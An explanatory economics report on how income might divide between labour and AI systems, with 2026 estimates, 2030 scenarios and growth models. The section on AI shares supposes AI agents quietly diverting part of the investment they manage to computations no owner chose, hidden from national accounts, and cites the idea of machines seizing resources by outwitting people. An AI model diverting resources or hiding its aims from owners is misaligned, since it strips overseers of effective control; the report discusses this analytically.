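# The share of the economy that goes to AI systems while humans stay in control

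## What would it mean for AI systems to have a share of the economy?

The AI share of an economy is the part of its income or output that goes to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. This can mean the income the systems earn for their owners, the chips and power plants needed to build and run them, or the resources they direct to purposes of their own. People never had to distinguish these meanings for a tractor, which has no purposes and whose owner decides how to use the money it brings in. The distinction is harder to ignore for software that plans, buys and negotiates by itself. Some economists now model economies in which such software and the machines it runs produce nearly all output. This report considers the case in which people still own those machines, write the laws and can switch the systems off.

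### How an economy's income divides

National income is what the people and firms of a country earn in a year from producing goods and services. Every dollar that a buyer spends on something new is a dollar that somebody on the selling side earns, so total spending equals total earnings, apart from errors of measurement. Karabarbounis (2023) gives a small example in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*. An economy produces 100 dollars of output. Firms pay 60 dollars to workers and keep 40 as profit. They pay 20 dollars of the profit to shareholders as dividends and spend the other 20 on new capital goods such as machines. Households spend all their wages and dividends, so consumption is 80 dollars. It is easy to confuse the division of income into 60 dollars of wages and 40 of profit with the division of spending into 80 dollars of consumption and 20 of investment, because both add up to the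 same 100 dollars.

The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for their work, 60 per cent in the example. The capital share is the part that goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land, software and firms. In real accounts, some income combines the two. In the United States in 2019, employees received 11.4 trillion dollars out of a gross domestic product of 21.5 trillion, and another 1.6 trillion went to people who run unincorporated businesses. The income of a driver for the ride-hailing firm Uber, for example, is partly a wage for driving and partly a return on the car, and no tax form separates the two. Karabarbounis favours leaving such mixed income, and taxes on production, out of the calculation, which on his figures gives a labour share of about 62 per cent for that year.

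In the textbook account, a competitive market divides income by paying each input what its last unit adds. Suppose a warehouse has ten packers, the going wage is 150 dollars a day, and an eleventh packer would add 200 dollars a day to the warehouse's earnings. The owner hires the eleventh packer and keeps hiring, but each new packer adds a little less because they all share the same benches, and the owner stops when the next one would add only 150. If the wage were lower, a rival could profit by offering slightly more, and the bidding would close the gap. All the packers earn 150, including the first, without whom the warehouse would ship nothing. So an input's pay depends on how much one more unit would add, which is largely a matter of how scarce the input is, and hardly at all on how badly the business would do without any of it. Actual firms depart from this. Karabarbounis notes that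 a firm that can charge more than its costs pays all its inputs less than they add, and that a firm with power over its workers holds down wages in particular.

It therefore matters a great deal whether an input's share of income rises or falls as the input becomes more plentiful. Two inputs are gross complements if making one more plentiful lowers its share, and gross substitutes if it raises that share. If a taxi firm with ten cars and ten drivers gets ten more cars but nobody to drive them, the extra cars add almost nothing to the fares. The rent for a car collapses, and the drivers, who are now the bottleneck, can claim most of the takings. Cars and drivers are gross complements in this case. If the cars can drive themselves, cars and drivers are gross substitutes. Each additional car brings in fares whether or not a driver is free, so the drivers' share of the takings shrinks as the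 fleet grows, even though they are as good at their job as before.

### Why the labour share has been so steady

Machines have become far more plentiful since the Industrial Revolution, yet by the usual measures around 60 per cent of income has still gone to wages. John Maynard Keynes noticed this stability in British and American figures in 1939 and called it "a bit of a miracle". In 1957 Nicholas Kaldor listed it among the basic facts that a theory of growth has to explain, and economists still call it a Kaldor fact.

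*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of what economic theory implies about very capable AI, gives the standard explanation for the stable split of income between capital and labour. On this account, the two are currently gross complements, or at most on the borderline between complements and substitutes. Capital grows along with output because people save part of what they earn and build machines with it, but the number of workers does not grow that way. Labour is therefore the scarce input, and the most profitable inventions tend to be those that make each hour of labour more productive. An engineer with a computer, for example, counts as several engineers with slide rules. In the developed world, such improvements have run at about 2 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution. The effective supply of labour thus keeps up with the supply of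 machines, and the split of income stays the same.

In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Philip Trammell and Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind. Imas found it astonishing that labour's share of income had survived so much automation. Patel thought it natural, since labour and capital will both get paid if everything requires both. Imas objected that some things have already been completely automated, and Trammell replied that in one sense nothing has. If one traces American computers and electronics back through their supply chain, including the machines that made them and the machines that made those machines, only about half of the value goes to capital, and that fraction has been very stable. Trammell's reply seems the important one, because it means the long record of a steady labour share comes from economies that needed people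 somewhere in every chain of production, and so is weak evidence about an economy that doesn't.

The labour share is also less steady than is often assumed. Krämer's *Bowley's Law* (2011) traces how economists came to treat its constancy as something like a law, although the data fluctuate strongly. Robert Solow had already suggested in 1958 that the constancy "may be an optical illusion". Pooling several measures, Karabarbounis finds that the American labour share fell by roughly 5 percentage points between 1929 and 2022, or by about 7 points if the starting point is after the Second World War. He also finds declines in 13 of the world's 16 largest economies. The official American series covers only businesses outside farming, so its level can't be compared with his. Conversable Economist's *Behind declining labor share of income* (2018) reports that this series ranged between 61 and 65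 per cent from the 1950s through the 1990s and then began to drop. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts it at 53.0 per cent for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. These recent figures are provisional. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) had given an even lower figure, 52.8 per cent, for the previous quarter, so the Bureau must since have revised it upward.

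Economists dispute how much of the fall is real. *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, 2019) attributes the whole US fall to a change in how statisticians treat software, research and similar products. When spending on these counts as investment instead of a running cost, measured output rises and the extra income goes to capital, so the labour share drops even though nobody's wage has changed. Gilbert Cette, Lorraine Koehl and Thomas Philippon studied advanced economies in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The labor share is not in general falling* (2019). After correcting for the choice of start and end dates, self-employment and housing income, they found no general decline, though the United States after 2000 still puzzled them.

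Karabarbounis doubts both arguments. He argues that software and research bring their owners returns in later years, so they should count in income as investment. He also thinks it unlikely that measurement quirks would lower the figures in countries as different as India and the United States. His first point looks right, and because a trained AI model is software, the same accounting choice will affect any attempt to measure what AI earns. The evidence on his second point is mixed. In Britain, for instance, the labour share has fallen only two points since 1981, according to Economics Observatory's *What share of the economic pie goes to workers*. But all sides are arguing about a change of a few percentage points across most of a century, and the American decline began about twenty years before AI systems could do much paid work.

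### Three AI shares

The AI production share is the part of income that pays for the services of AI software and the machines it runs, whoever receives the money. It is narrower than the capital share, which also includes the rent on a field or a block of flats.

The AI absorption share is a spending-side measure of the part of output that goes to maintaining and expanding AI systems and their hardware rather than to human consumption. The idea comes from Korinek (2018), *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, a set of conference slides by Trammell's co-author. Conventional economics treats people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek instead described both as entities that absorb spending to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and that supply services to production. A data centre absorbs replacement chips much as a herd of cattle absorbs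 hay. Korinek points out that absorbing resources in this sense does not require consciousness. Under this description, human and machine absorption add up to total output.

The AI-held share is the part of income that AI systems spend on their own goals, either because they legally own it or because nobody stops them. Korinek's slides cover both routes. Within a system of property rights, machines might start with an endowment or build one up because they are more productive or more patient than people. Outside that system, they might extract resources by outwitting people or using force. He gives the computer virus as a present-day example.

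Suppose an economy earns 100 in a year, of which 85 pays for AI and the machines it runs, 5 pays for human work, and 10 pays for land. (The figure for land is generous, since Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that natural resources take less than 5 per cent of income today.) People own all the machines, programs and land, so they receive all 100. They consume 30 and reinvest 70 in machines. The AI production share is then 85 per cent, the AI absorption share is 70 per cent, and the AI-held share is 0. These shares are not meant to add up to 100 per cent, because the production share measures where income comes from and the absorption share measures how it is used.

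The labour share in this economy is 5 per cent, but people consume 30 per cent of output, six times what they earn by working. A smaller share can also be a larger amount. If the economy has meanwhile grown tenfold, that 30 per cent is nearly four times the 80 dollars that households consumed in Karabarbounis's example.

Owners could freely choose an absorption share of 70, even though it may look as if the machines had already taken over. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's controlling shareholder, who could have the company pay out its wealth as dividends and spend his part on consumption, but prefers to let it compound while Meta builds more data centres. Karabarbounis argues more generally that investment is no loss to its owners, because their welfare depends on all their future consumption and not on what they consume this year. That reasoning holds as long as the owners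 or their heirs can eventually take the money out and spend it as they like.

Now suppose the AI agents that manage the 70 divert 5 of it. They order servers, as the owners expect, but use them for computations that no owner chose.

| Share of an income of 100 | Before the diversion | After the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 5 | 5 |
| AI production share | 85 | 85 |
| AI absorption share | 70 | 70 |
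| AI-held share | 0 | 5 |

The servers are still AI hardware, so the absorption share does not change. (It would have dropped to 65 if the agents had spent the 5 on something other than AI systems.) People still consume 30 and hold every title. The national accounts would be identical in the two cases, because they record who bought what, not whose purposes the purchase served. To detect the 5, someone would have to examine what the servers are doing and understand it.

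### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the legal right to own, direct and shut down AI systems. People in the example still have full formal control after the diversion. Effective control is the ability to use that right to get the outcomes one wants, and the diversion is a small failure of effective control.

The gap between formal and effective control is familiar from ordinary companies. A woman who inherits every share in a chemicals firm has complete formal control, since she can dismiss the directors, sell the plants or close the business. But if she knows no chemistry and the managers tell her that the firm must build a new plant, she cannot tell a sound plan from one that mostly advances their careers. Her effective control extends about as far as her ability to notice that something has gone wrong and to find somebody better. She can hire auditors, compare her dividends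 with those of rival firms, or pay a second team of managers to criticise the first, but these remedies work only if someone she can trust understands the business. If she happens to have honest managers, she could do very well for decades, and outsiders could not tell her from an owner who understood everything until she and the managers wanted different things.

Korinek's slides open with a related puzzle. An observer from another galaxy sees people on Earth carrying little black boxes that they constantly check. Do the people control the boxes, or do the boxes control the people? The answer is clear under property law, but much less obvious from behaviour alone, which is what the observer is watching.

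The AI-held share is also an imperfect measure of whether people have effective control. A shop owner whose staff take the odd chocolate bar still controls the shop in every sense that matters to him, so a small AI-held share need not mean that people have lost control. It is more troubling that people could lose control even when the share is zero. Owners might approve every investment plan their AI systems draw up because they have no way to judge the plans, while the systems faithfully pursue a mistaken idea of what the owners want. The AI-held share would be zero because the systems have no ends of their own, but 70 per cent of output would go to uses that no person had really chosen.

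A low AI-held share is therefore not enough by itself. The question is whether the AI production share and the AI absorption share can both be very high while the AI-held share stays near zero and people keep effective control. The accounting allows this, since the accounts in the first column of the table are consistent, but it doesn't show whether an economy could stay in that column year after year.

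## How large is the AI share today, and what is forecast for 2030?

The national accounts do not report AI separately, so estimates of its share have to be built from company reports. For the United States in late 2026, the AI production share is probably less than 1 per cent of income, and the AI absorption share is between 2 and 3 per cent. Both estimates are rough, and counting the same dollar twice can easily produce much larger ones.

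### What AI earns

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had to disclose its accounts because it plans to sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports revenue of 16.96 billion dollars for the third quarter of 2026, or about 68 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts American output at over 30 trillion dollars a year, so this one company's sales equal about 0.2 per cent of it (68 ÷ 30,000). Some of its customers are presumably abroad, which lowers the American figure, but including rival developers would raise the total. Press figures for the revenue of OpenAI, its main rival, rest on unnamed sources, so a total that included them would be at least as uncertain. If the whole industry sold three times as much as Anthropic, its sales would equal about 0.7 per cent of American output.

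Revenue is not the same as value added, which is what a firm's sales bring in minus what it pays other firms for supplies. A baker who sells a loaf for 4 dollars and paid 1 dollar for the flour has added 3. Anthropic's flour is computing. Its compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were 14.4 billion dollars higher than a year earlier, a rise of 329 per cent. The earlier figure must then have been about 4.4 billion and the new one about 18.8 billion. Revenue over the same nine months was 33.2 billion, which leaves about 14.5 billion, less whatever else the company bought. (Statisticians complicate this by treating a firm's own research as something it produces, valued at cost. A training run can therefore add to measured output before anyone has bought the model.)

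Much of the 18.8 billion also appears as revenue at the cloud companies, which rent out servers. In the third quarter Google's cloud business took in 30.7 billion dollars and Microsoft's Azure 33.2 billion, according to Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, and Amazon's took in 46 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Adding Anthropic's 17 billion to these figures would count its rented servers twice. To avoid this, one can add up the value added at each stage or count only the final sale. The final sale is easier to use for the AI production share. When a law firm pays 100 dollars for Claude, the money covers both servers and software, and only part of it, such as the programmers' wages, pays for something other than AI.

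The revenue of the three cloud businesses also gives a rough ceiling for AI that companies sell as a service. Together they took in 110 billion dollars in the quarter, or about 1.5 per cent of American output. That figure covers customers all over the world and includes ordinary websites and databases. It leaves out AI that firms use in-house. Google, for example, earned 82 billion dollars in the same quarter from advertising, where software chooses which advertisement to show to whom, and there is no agreed way to measure how much of that revenue is due to AI.

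### What AI absorbs

The four largest operators of data centres are Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their capital spending in the third quarter at more than 210 billion dollars, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. That is equal to 2.8 per cent of a quarter's American output, which is about 7.5 trillion dollars. The companies expect to spend between 720 and 740 billion dollars in the whole of 2026, or about 2.4 per cent of a year's output.

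Not all of this spending is on AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, though Finance.ua, relaying the Financial Times, reports that most of the money went on chips and server sites. The spending also includes imports, which statisticians subtract when they calculate GDP. If Meta buys a server made in Taiwan, for example, the purchase still counts in full as Meta's capital spending. However, the figure leaves out every other builder of data centres, as well as the electricity and repairs that keep the machines running, which also belong in the absorption share. The first two problems make the figure too high and the omissions make it too low, so 2 to 3 per cent seems a fair estimate.

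Adding Anthropic's computing bill to capital spending would also count money twice, because the bill is mostly rent on servers that another company has already bought. Anthropic has also committed to about 895 billion dollars of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That figure is a total of promised payments rather than annual spending, so comparing it with a single year's output would make AI's share of the economy look far larger than it is.

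AI therefore seems to use more of the economy's output than it yet earns. The owners are making up the difference, partly by forgoing cash. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta spent nothing on share buybacks in the first nine months of 2026, after spending more than 66 billion dollars in the same months of 2025. Shareholders can punish that choice by selling, and the big technology companies lost almost 900 billion dollars of market value after they published their third-quarter results. Bank of America nevertheless expects the spending to continue. It estimates that the large cloud companies could spend up to 1,163 billion dollars in 2027, nearly 4 per cent of today's American output, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

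### Has the labour share moved yet?

The official American labour share has fallen to a record low of 53.0 per cent, but there is little evidence in the productivity figures that AI is the cause. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, the same as its average since 1947. If AI were already replacing workers on a scale that moved the national figures, output per hour would probably be growing unusually fast, or hours worked would be falling. Hours instead rose slightly over the past year.

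Hourly pay rose by 4.5 per cent over that year and output per hour by 2.1 per cent, so the labour cost of a unit of output rose by 2.4 per cent. Labour's share still fell because the prices firms charged must have risen by more. The Bureau will revise the quarter's figures on 8 December 2026, and its latest revision changed the data back to 2021, so a change of a few tenths of a point means little. Economists also still dispute whether accounting explains the long decline. If it does, as Koh and colleagues argue, heavy spending on AI models will push the measured share down further, whether or not anyone loses work.

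### How the Anthropic Institute's scenarios work

The most detailed figures for 2030 come from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute. The paper divides the economy's work into many small tasks, such as reviewing one contract, that either a person or capital can perform. In the model, AI can do tasks only in "cognitive" jobs, not in jobs such as construction worker or electrician. Cognitive jobs are those in management, professional, sales and office work, and they make up 62 per cent of American employment.

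In the middle scenario, AI can affect 30 per cent of the work people used to do by 2030, and firms use it on 40 per cent of that, or 12 per cent of the work (0.30 × 0.40). AI lowers the cost of the work it is used on by 0.45 in logarithmic units, or about 36 per cent. Labour initially made up 60 per cent of all costs, so the economy's overall productivity rises by roughly 0.60 × 0.12 × 0.45, or about 3 per cent.

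The effect on the labour share depends on how much of this work AI does alone. In this scenario it does three quarters of it alone, which is 9 per cent of labour's old work, and new human tasks replace a quarter of the loss. Labour therefore loses a net 6.75 per cent of its work, or about 4 points of national income, because the whole wage for a piece of work goes to the owners of capital once a machine takes it over, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper. Labour regains about 1.2 points because firms still need the work that people do, which has become expensive relative to automated work. It loses about 0.9 points because capital is now in short supply and its owners can charge more for it. Together, these effects reduce the labour share from 60 per cent to about 56.3 per cent (60 − 4 + 1.2 − 0.9). The exact solution is 56.1 per cent.

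The other two scenarios use the same machinery with different inputs.

| In 2030, per cent | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's work that AI can affect | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Part of that on which firms use AI | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Part of AI's work done without a person | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| GDP, relative to no AI | +1.6 | +8.3 | +32.4 |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
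| Wage in cognitive jobs, relative to no AI | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Wage in other jobs, relative to no AI | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Labour share (60 without AI) | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| AI production share (implied by the equations) | 1 | 4 | 12 |

The labour shares in the table are not comparable with the official figure of 53.0 per cent, which excludes about a quarter of GDP. Comparing them would wrongly suggest that American workers' share has already fallen by more than it does by 2030 in the substantial scenario.

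In the extreme scenario, the economy is a third larger than it would have been without AI, but labour's share of it is a quarter smaller, so total labour income is almost exactly the same. All of the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Average wages still rise because fewer people are working.

The direction of wages is much less certain than that of the labour share because it depends on how quickly the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 per cent rise in the return on capital increases its supply by 3 per cent. They chose this fairly high figure because companies can build computing capacity in a year or two and raise money worldwide, and the present pace of data-centre building gives their choice some support. Under this assumption, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 10 per cent higher than without AI. It would be 9 per cent lower if the supply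 of capital rose by only 1 per cent, and 30 per cent higher if capital were available without limit at the old price. The labour share falls in all three cases, to between 41 and 49 per cent.

The last row of the table needs explaining, since Korinek and colleagues do not report an AI production share. In the extreme scenario AI takes over, without human help, work that used to account for 16 per cent of all spending. It does this work at about half the old cost. Firms respond by buying more of it, but not twice as much, so it ends up with about 12 per cent of income. The capital share rises by almost 15 points, and the other 3 go to owners of capital in general, whose buildings and lorries have become scarcer. AI's share of income can thus lag well behind its share of the work, and it lags further the cheaper AI gets. (The row leaves out AI that assists a worker, because in the model such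 help raises the worker's output and nobody pays for it separately.)

The same equations give an AI production share of about 0.5% for mid-2026, reasonably close to the estimate from company revenue.

### How plausible is the range?

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Peter McCrory, one of the researchers, says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the scenarios are "not predetermined". The scenarios come from an institute whose parent company sells AI, although several of the researchers' sharpest academic critics commented on a draft.

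One of those readers was the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose 2025 estimate is the best-known sceptical one. Korinek and colleagues place it slightly below their modest scenario, and figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are of a similar size. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, produced an independent forecast in 2025 that Korinek and colleagues place near their substantial scenario. Little of this disagreement is about economic theory. Acemoglu calculates his productivity gain in essentially the same way, by multiplying the share of work that AI affects by the saving on each piece. The sceptics expect AI to reach less of the work, or to save less on it, and researchers can measure both as the years pass.

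The public's expectations fall in the middle. In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults, for the researchers, what AI will be able to do by 2030 and how much people will use it. With these answers as inputs, the model gives a median labour share of 57.2 per cent. This supports the substantial scenario less strongly than it appears to, because the respondents didn't forecast the labour share themselves and only 3,259 of them answered all the questions. They also disagreed widely, with about 30 per cent expecting AI to save no time on a task suited to it and 49 per cent expecting it to cut the time at least in half.

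The scenarios can also be checked against revenue. In the modest scenario, payments for automated work in 2030 come to about 350 billion dollars a year, roughly five times Anthropic's present rate of sales. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter, and at that pace its sales alone would reach that level in little more than a year. The extreme scenario needs about 5.2 trillion dollars, more than seventy times Anthropic's present rate. On these numbers the modest scenario looks low, and some of the paper's reviewers also felt that it understates what the data already show. Others regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment. But one young company's growth is an unreliable basis for a forecast. Anthropic's revenue had grown by 144 per cent in the quarter before, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company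 has slipped back into an operating loss.

These figures don't show how income would be divided in the long run. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. It also assumes that more than a third of human work stays beyond AI's reach, so people remain the scarce input, and wages outside cognitive jobs rise by a third even in the extreme scenario. If AI stopped improving at that point and the supply of capital caught up, the labour share would recover from 45 to about 49 per cent. The assumption that protects those wages would no longer hold if machines learned to do the remaining work as well.

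## Under what conditions does automated production take nearly all income?

Automated production takes nearly all income if machines can do every kind of work that growth depends on and people keep adding more machines. If some essential work remains that only people can do, labour can keep a large share of income indefinitely, even when that work has become a tiny part of economic activity. Both results come from closely related models that differ in their assumptions about what machines will be able to do and how fast their number grows.

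### The elasticity of substitution

The simplest model has two inputs, capital (K) and labour (L), and combines them into output (Y) with a constant-elasticity function:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number a sets how much capital counts for at the outset. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms swap one input for the other. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines, firms use σ per cent more machines per worker. Capital and labour are gross complements if σ is below 1 and gross substitutes if it is above 1. When each input earns what its last unit adds, the capital share is

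aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]

The ratio of the capital share to the labour share is then a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^ρ. Suppose capital starts with 40 per cent of income, so the ratio is 40 to 60, or 0.667. Capital then grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, so the ratio falls to a hundredth of its old value and the capital share falls to about 0.7 per cent. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5, so the ratio grows by the square root of 100, or tenfold, and the capital share rises to about 87 per cent.

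If σ is exactly 1, the function takes a form that economists call Cobb-Douglas. As *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains, the shares then stay fixed whatever happens to technology. The same formulas also give output and the wage after the hundredfold rise in capital:

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share (40% before) | Output, as a multiple | Wage, as a multiple |
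|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 40% | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 87% | 21 | 4.6 |
| Perfect substitutes | 98.5% | 41 | 1.0 |

The wage does not follow the labour share. With an elasticity of 2, workers lose most of their share but earn 4.6 times as much as before. They receive over 99 per cent of income when the elasticity is 0.5, but total income is much smaller than in the first case, so they earn only 2.7 times as much as before. The wage stays the same only when a machine is a perfect replacement for a worker.

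In Trammell and Korinek's reading of the evidence, today's elasticity is 1 or below. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) treats the figure as contested, partly because a country's machines and buildings may not add up to one thing with one stable elasticity. Past estimates are a poor guide anyway, since a program that did an accountant's whole job would change the elasticity itself. It therefore helps to model the jobs directly.

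### Work that machines cannot do

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, likewise divide production into many tasks, of which machines do some and people do the rest. The tasks are gross complements, so a shortage of any one of them holds back the whole. If β is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, the ratio of the capital share to the labour share is

[β/(1 − β)]^(1 − ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

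In this formula, automating more tasks raises the capital share, but adding machines lowers it because ρ is negative. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend a smaller part of their income on them and more on whatever still requires human labor. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in 1967.

The next table shows the formula's results for an elasticity of 0.5, assuming one machine does as much of an automated task as one worker would.

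| Tasks machines can do | Machines per worker | Capital share | Wage (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 40% | 100 |
| 50% | 150 | 0.7% | 274 |
| 90% | 15 | 84% | 170 |
| 90% | 150 | 35% | 2,928 |
| 99% | 150 | 98.5% | 158 |
| 100% | 150 | 99.3% | 69 |

If machines can still do only half of the tasks, a hundredfold increase in machines cuts the capital share to 0.7 per cent, as before. If they can do nine tenths of the tasks by then, capital receives 35 per cent of income, close to its initial share, and the economy is 27 times larger. This roughly illustrates how the labour share could have stayed steady through two centuries of automation.

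Aghion and his co-authors simulate an economy that automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100 per cent, but the capital share of income levels off at around a third, so people still earn about two thirds of all income while doing fewer and fewer of the tasks. This is like a hospital where machines do everything except one step of each operation, and the surgeons who do that step receive two thirds of the bill.

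This result depends on some such step always remaining and on automation not running too far ahead of investment. In a footnote, Aghion and colleagues say that the capital share can still go to 100 per cent if the fraction automated each year is large enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches that outcome in a model where firms use data to automate. Tasks are gross complements there too, but automation spreads fast enough to overwhelm the cost disease. So complementarity between tasks does not by itself protect the labour share.

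### The race between automation and capital

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models automation by ranking tasks by complexity, measured as the computing power a machine needs to do each one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task a person can.) In the model, machines steadily become able to do more complex tasks. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually reach it and automation is complete. If there is no limit, some tasks always remain for people.

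Labour stays scarce in the model only while there are enough machines to do all the tasks that can be automated. When machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, there must be more than 9 machines for every worker, because the ratio has to exceed 90 to 10. At 99 per cent, there must be more than 99. If there are fewer, some people do work that a machine could also do, and the wage falls to what a machine earns. This threshold does not depend on the elasticity of substitution. The wage can fall steeply even before the threshold is reached. The table shows that with 150 machines per worker, the wage falls by about 95 per cent when automation goes from 90 to 99 per cent of tasks, although output more than doubles.

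When task complexity has no upper limit, the outcome depends on the percentage of remaining tasks automated each year. With Korinek and Suh's illustrative numbers, capital in a nearly automated economy grows by 18 per cent a year. If automation removes more than 18 per cent of the remaining tasks a year, machines remain scarce, wages stop growing and the labour share goes to zero. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages grow indefinitely but more slowly than output, so the labour share still goes to zero. (The paper says it goes to one, but this must be a slip, since its own growth rates imply zero.) Below 9 per cent, wages keep up with output and the labour share stays constant. In their business-as-usual scenario, the rate is 1 per cent and output grows by about 2 per cent a year.

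If task complexity has an upper limit, no amount of saving can keep wages up once automation is complete. When full automation takes twenty years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the end, and when it takes five, they collapse after about three. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of hard tasks unautomated. Wages collapse in that scenario too, but they recover around the ninth year, when people have built enough machines for labour to become scarce again. In year five, an economist could easily mistake this temporary collapse for a permanent one.

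Trammell and Korinek point out that people have a finite set of abilities, so machines that matched all of them could also do any new job people might invent. That seems right to me about what machines could do, but there could still be an endless tail of jobs that only people do, because laws or customs reserve some work for them.

High cost does not permanently prevent automation either, if wages keep rising. Suppose a nurse costs 100,000 dollars a year and a machine that can replace the nurse costs 10 million. If wages grow by 2 per cent a year, the machine breaks even after about 230 years, even if it never improves. In Trammell and Korinek's model, rising wages lead to full automation in this way.

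### Pay when computers can do all essential work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that some finite amount of computing power can do every kind of work, directing robots where the work is physical, and that computing power grows without limit. He then asks which work would actually be automated.

His answer depends on whether work is essential to growth. Work is a bottleneck if output can keep growing only when the amount of that work increases or its price rises without limit. He gives producing energy, feeding people and advancing science as likely examples. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays moderate. Crafts, hospitality and design may be examples. Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay with people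 alone.

Restrepo argues that people cannot rely on specialising in whatever they do relatively best, as countries do in trade, when one side keeps growing and the other does not. If only people supplied energy and computers supplied everything else, the economy would have ever more of everything else and the same amount of energy. Turning some computers over to energy would then be profitable, and sooner or later somebody would do it.

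From then on, a worker's value is the cost of the computing power she saves. Suppose the computing needed to do an hour of a plumber's work costs 40 dollars. Customers will pay her no more than that, and if computers also do her kind of work, competition will bring her wage close to it. She will still earn about 40 dollars an hour if the economy grows a thousandfold by adding computers. People who do supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise somebody would automate it. Labour's share of income therefore can't exceed the workforce's share of all computing power, counting human brains as computers, and that share shrinks towards zero as computers are added.

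Automated production would need far more computing power than exists now to take nearly all income. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's processors in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if software used computing power as efficiently as a brain does. The world has roughly 4 billion workers. For labour's share of income to fall to 1 per cent, virtual workers would have to outnumber human ones by about a hundred to one, which would take 40,000 times the capacity of those processors. Capacity has recently doubled about every ten months, and at that pace the increase would take about 13 years. Restrepo's highest estimate of a brain's computing power is a thousand times larger than the one used here, which would add about eight years. This calculation assumes that the software exists and leaves out robots, so it is best read as a minimum.

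### A falling share is not a falling wage

Restrepo also argues that total wages end up at least as high as they were before AI. Suppose a small cross-section of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and worked the old way. Their output would be worth their old wages. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving would raise total output, which is impossible if competitive markets already employ everyone where they add most to output. So they must earn at least their old wages outside the zone.

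Restrepo's guarantee is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because his starting point is an economy in which computers do no work. In the economy of the second table, the wage is 69 both with nothing automated and with everything automated, so his guarantee holds. But workers who began at 100, under partial automation, still lose almost a third of their pay. In *Discussion*, their published reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) similarly question whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation, which is the comparison that matters to people now employed.

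The argument also depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce inputs. If the old way of producing things needs land, people in the zone would have to outbid data centre owners for it, and Restrepo accepts that his proof then fails. Trammell and Korinek describe another way for wages to fall. In their example, some firms use only robots, while others employ people who work with ordinary equipment such as excavators. When robots improve, investors buy robots instead of excavators, so each builder has less equipment to work with. If equipment takes a third of the income in the firms that employ people, wages rise only if technology that makes workers more productive improves more than half as fast as the robots.

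In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share once the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI exceeds 1, but it lowers the wage only above an elasticity of about 3. Between those values, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of total income. The wage never fell in the first table because all capital there grew together. In this model, AI grows while other capital stays fixed, so if AI is a close enough substitute for labour, the wage falls as workers and AI share the same limited stock of buildings and vehicles.

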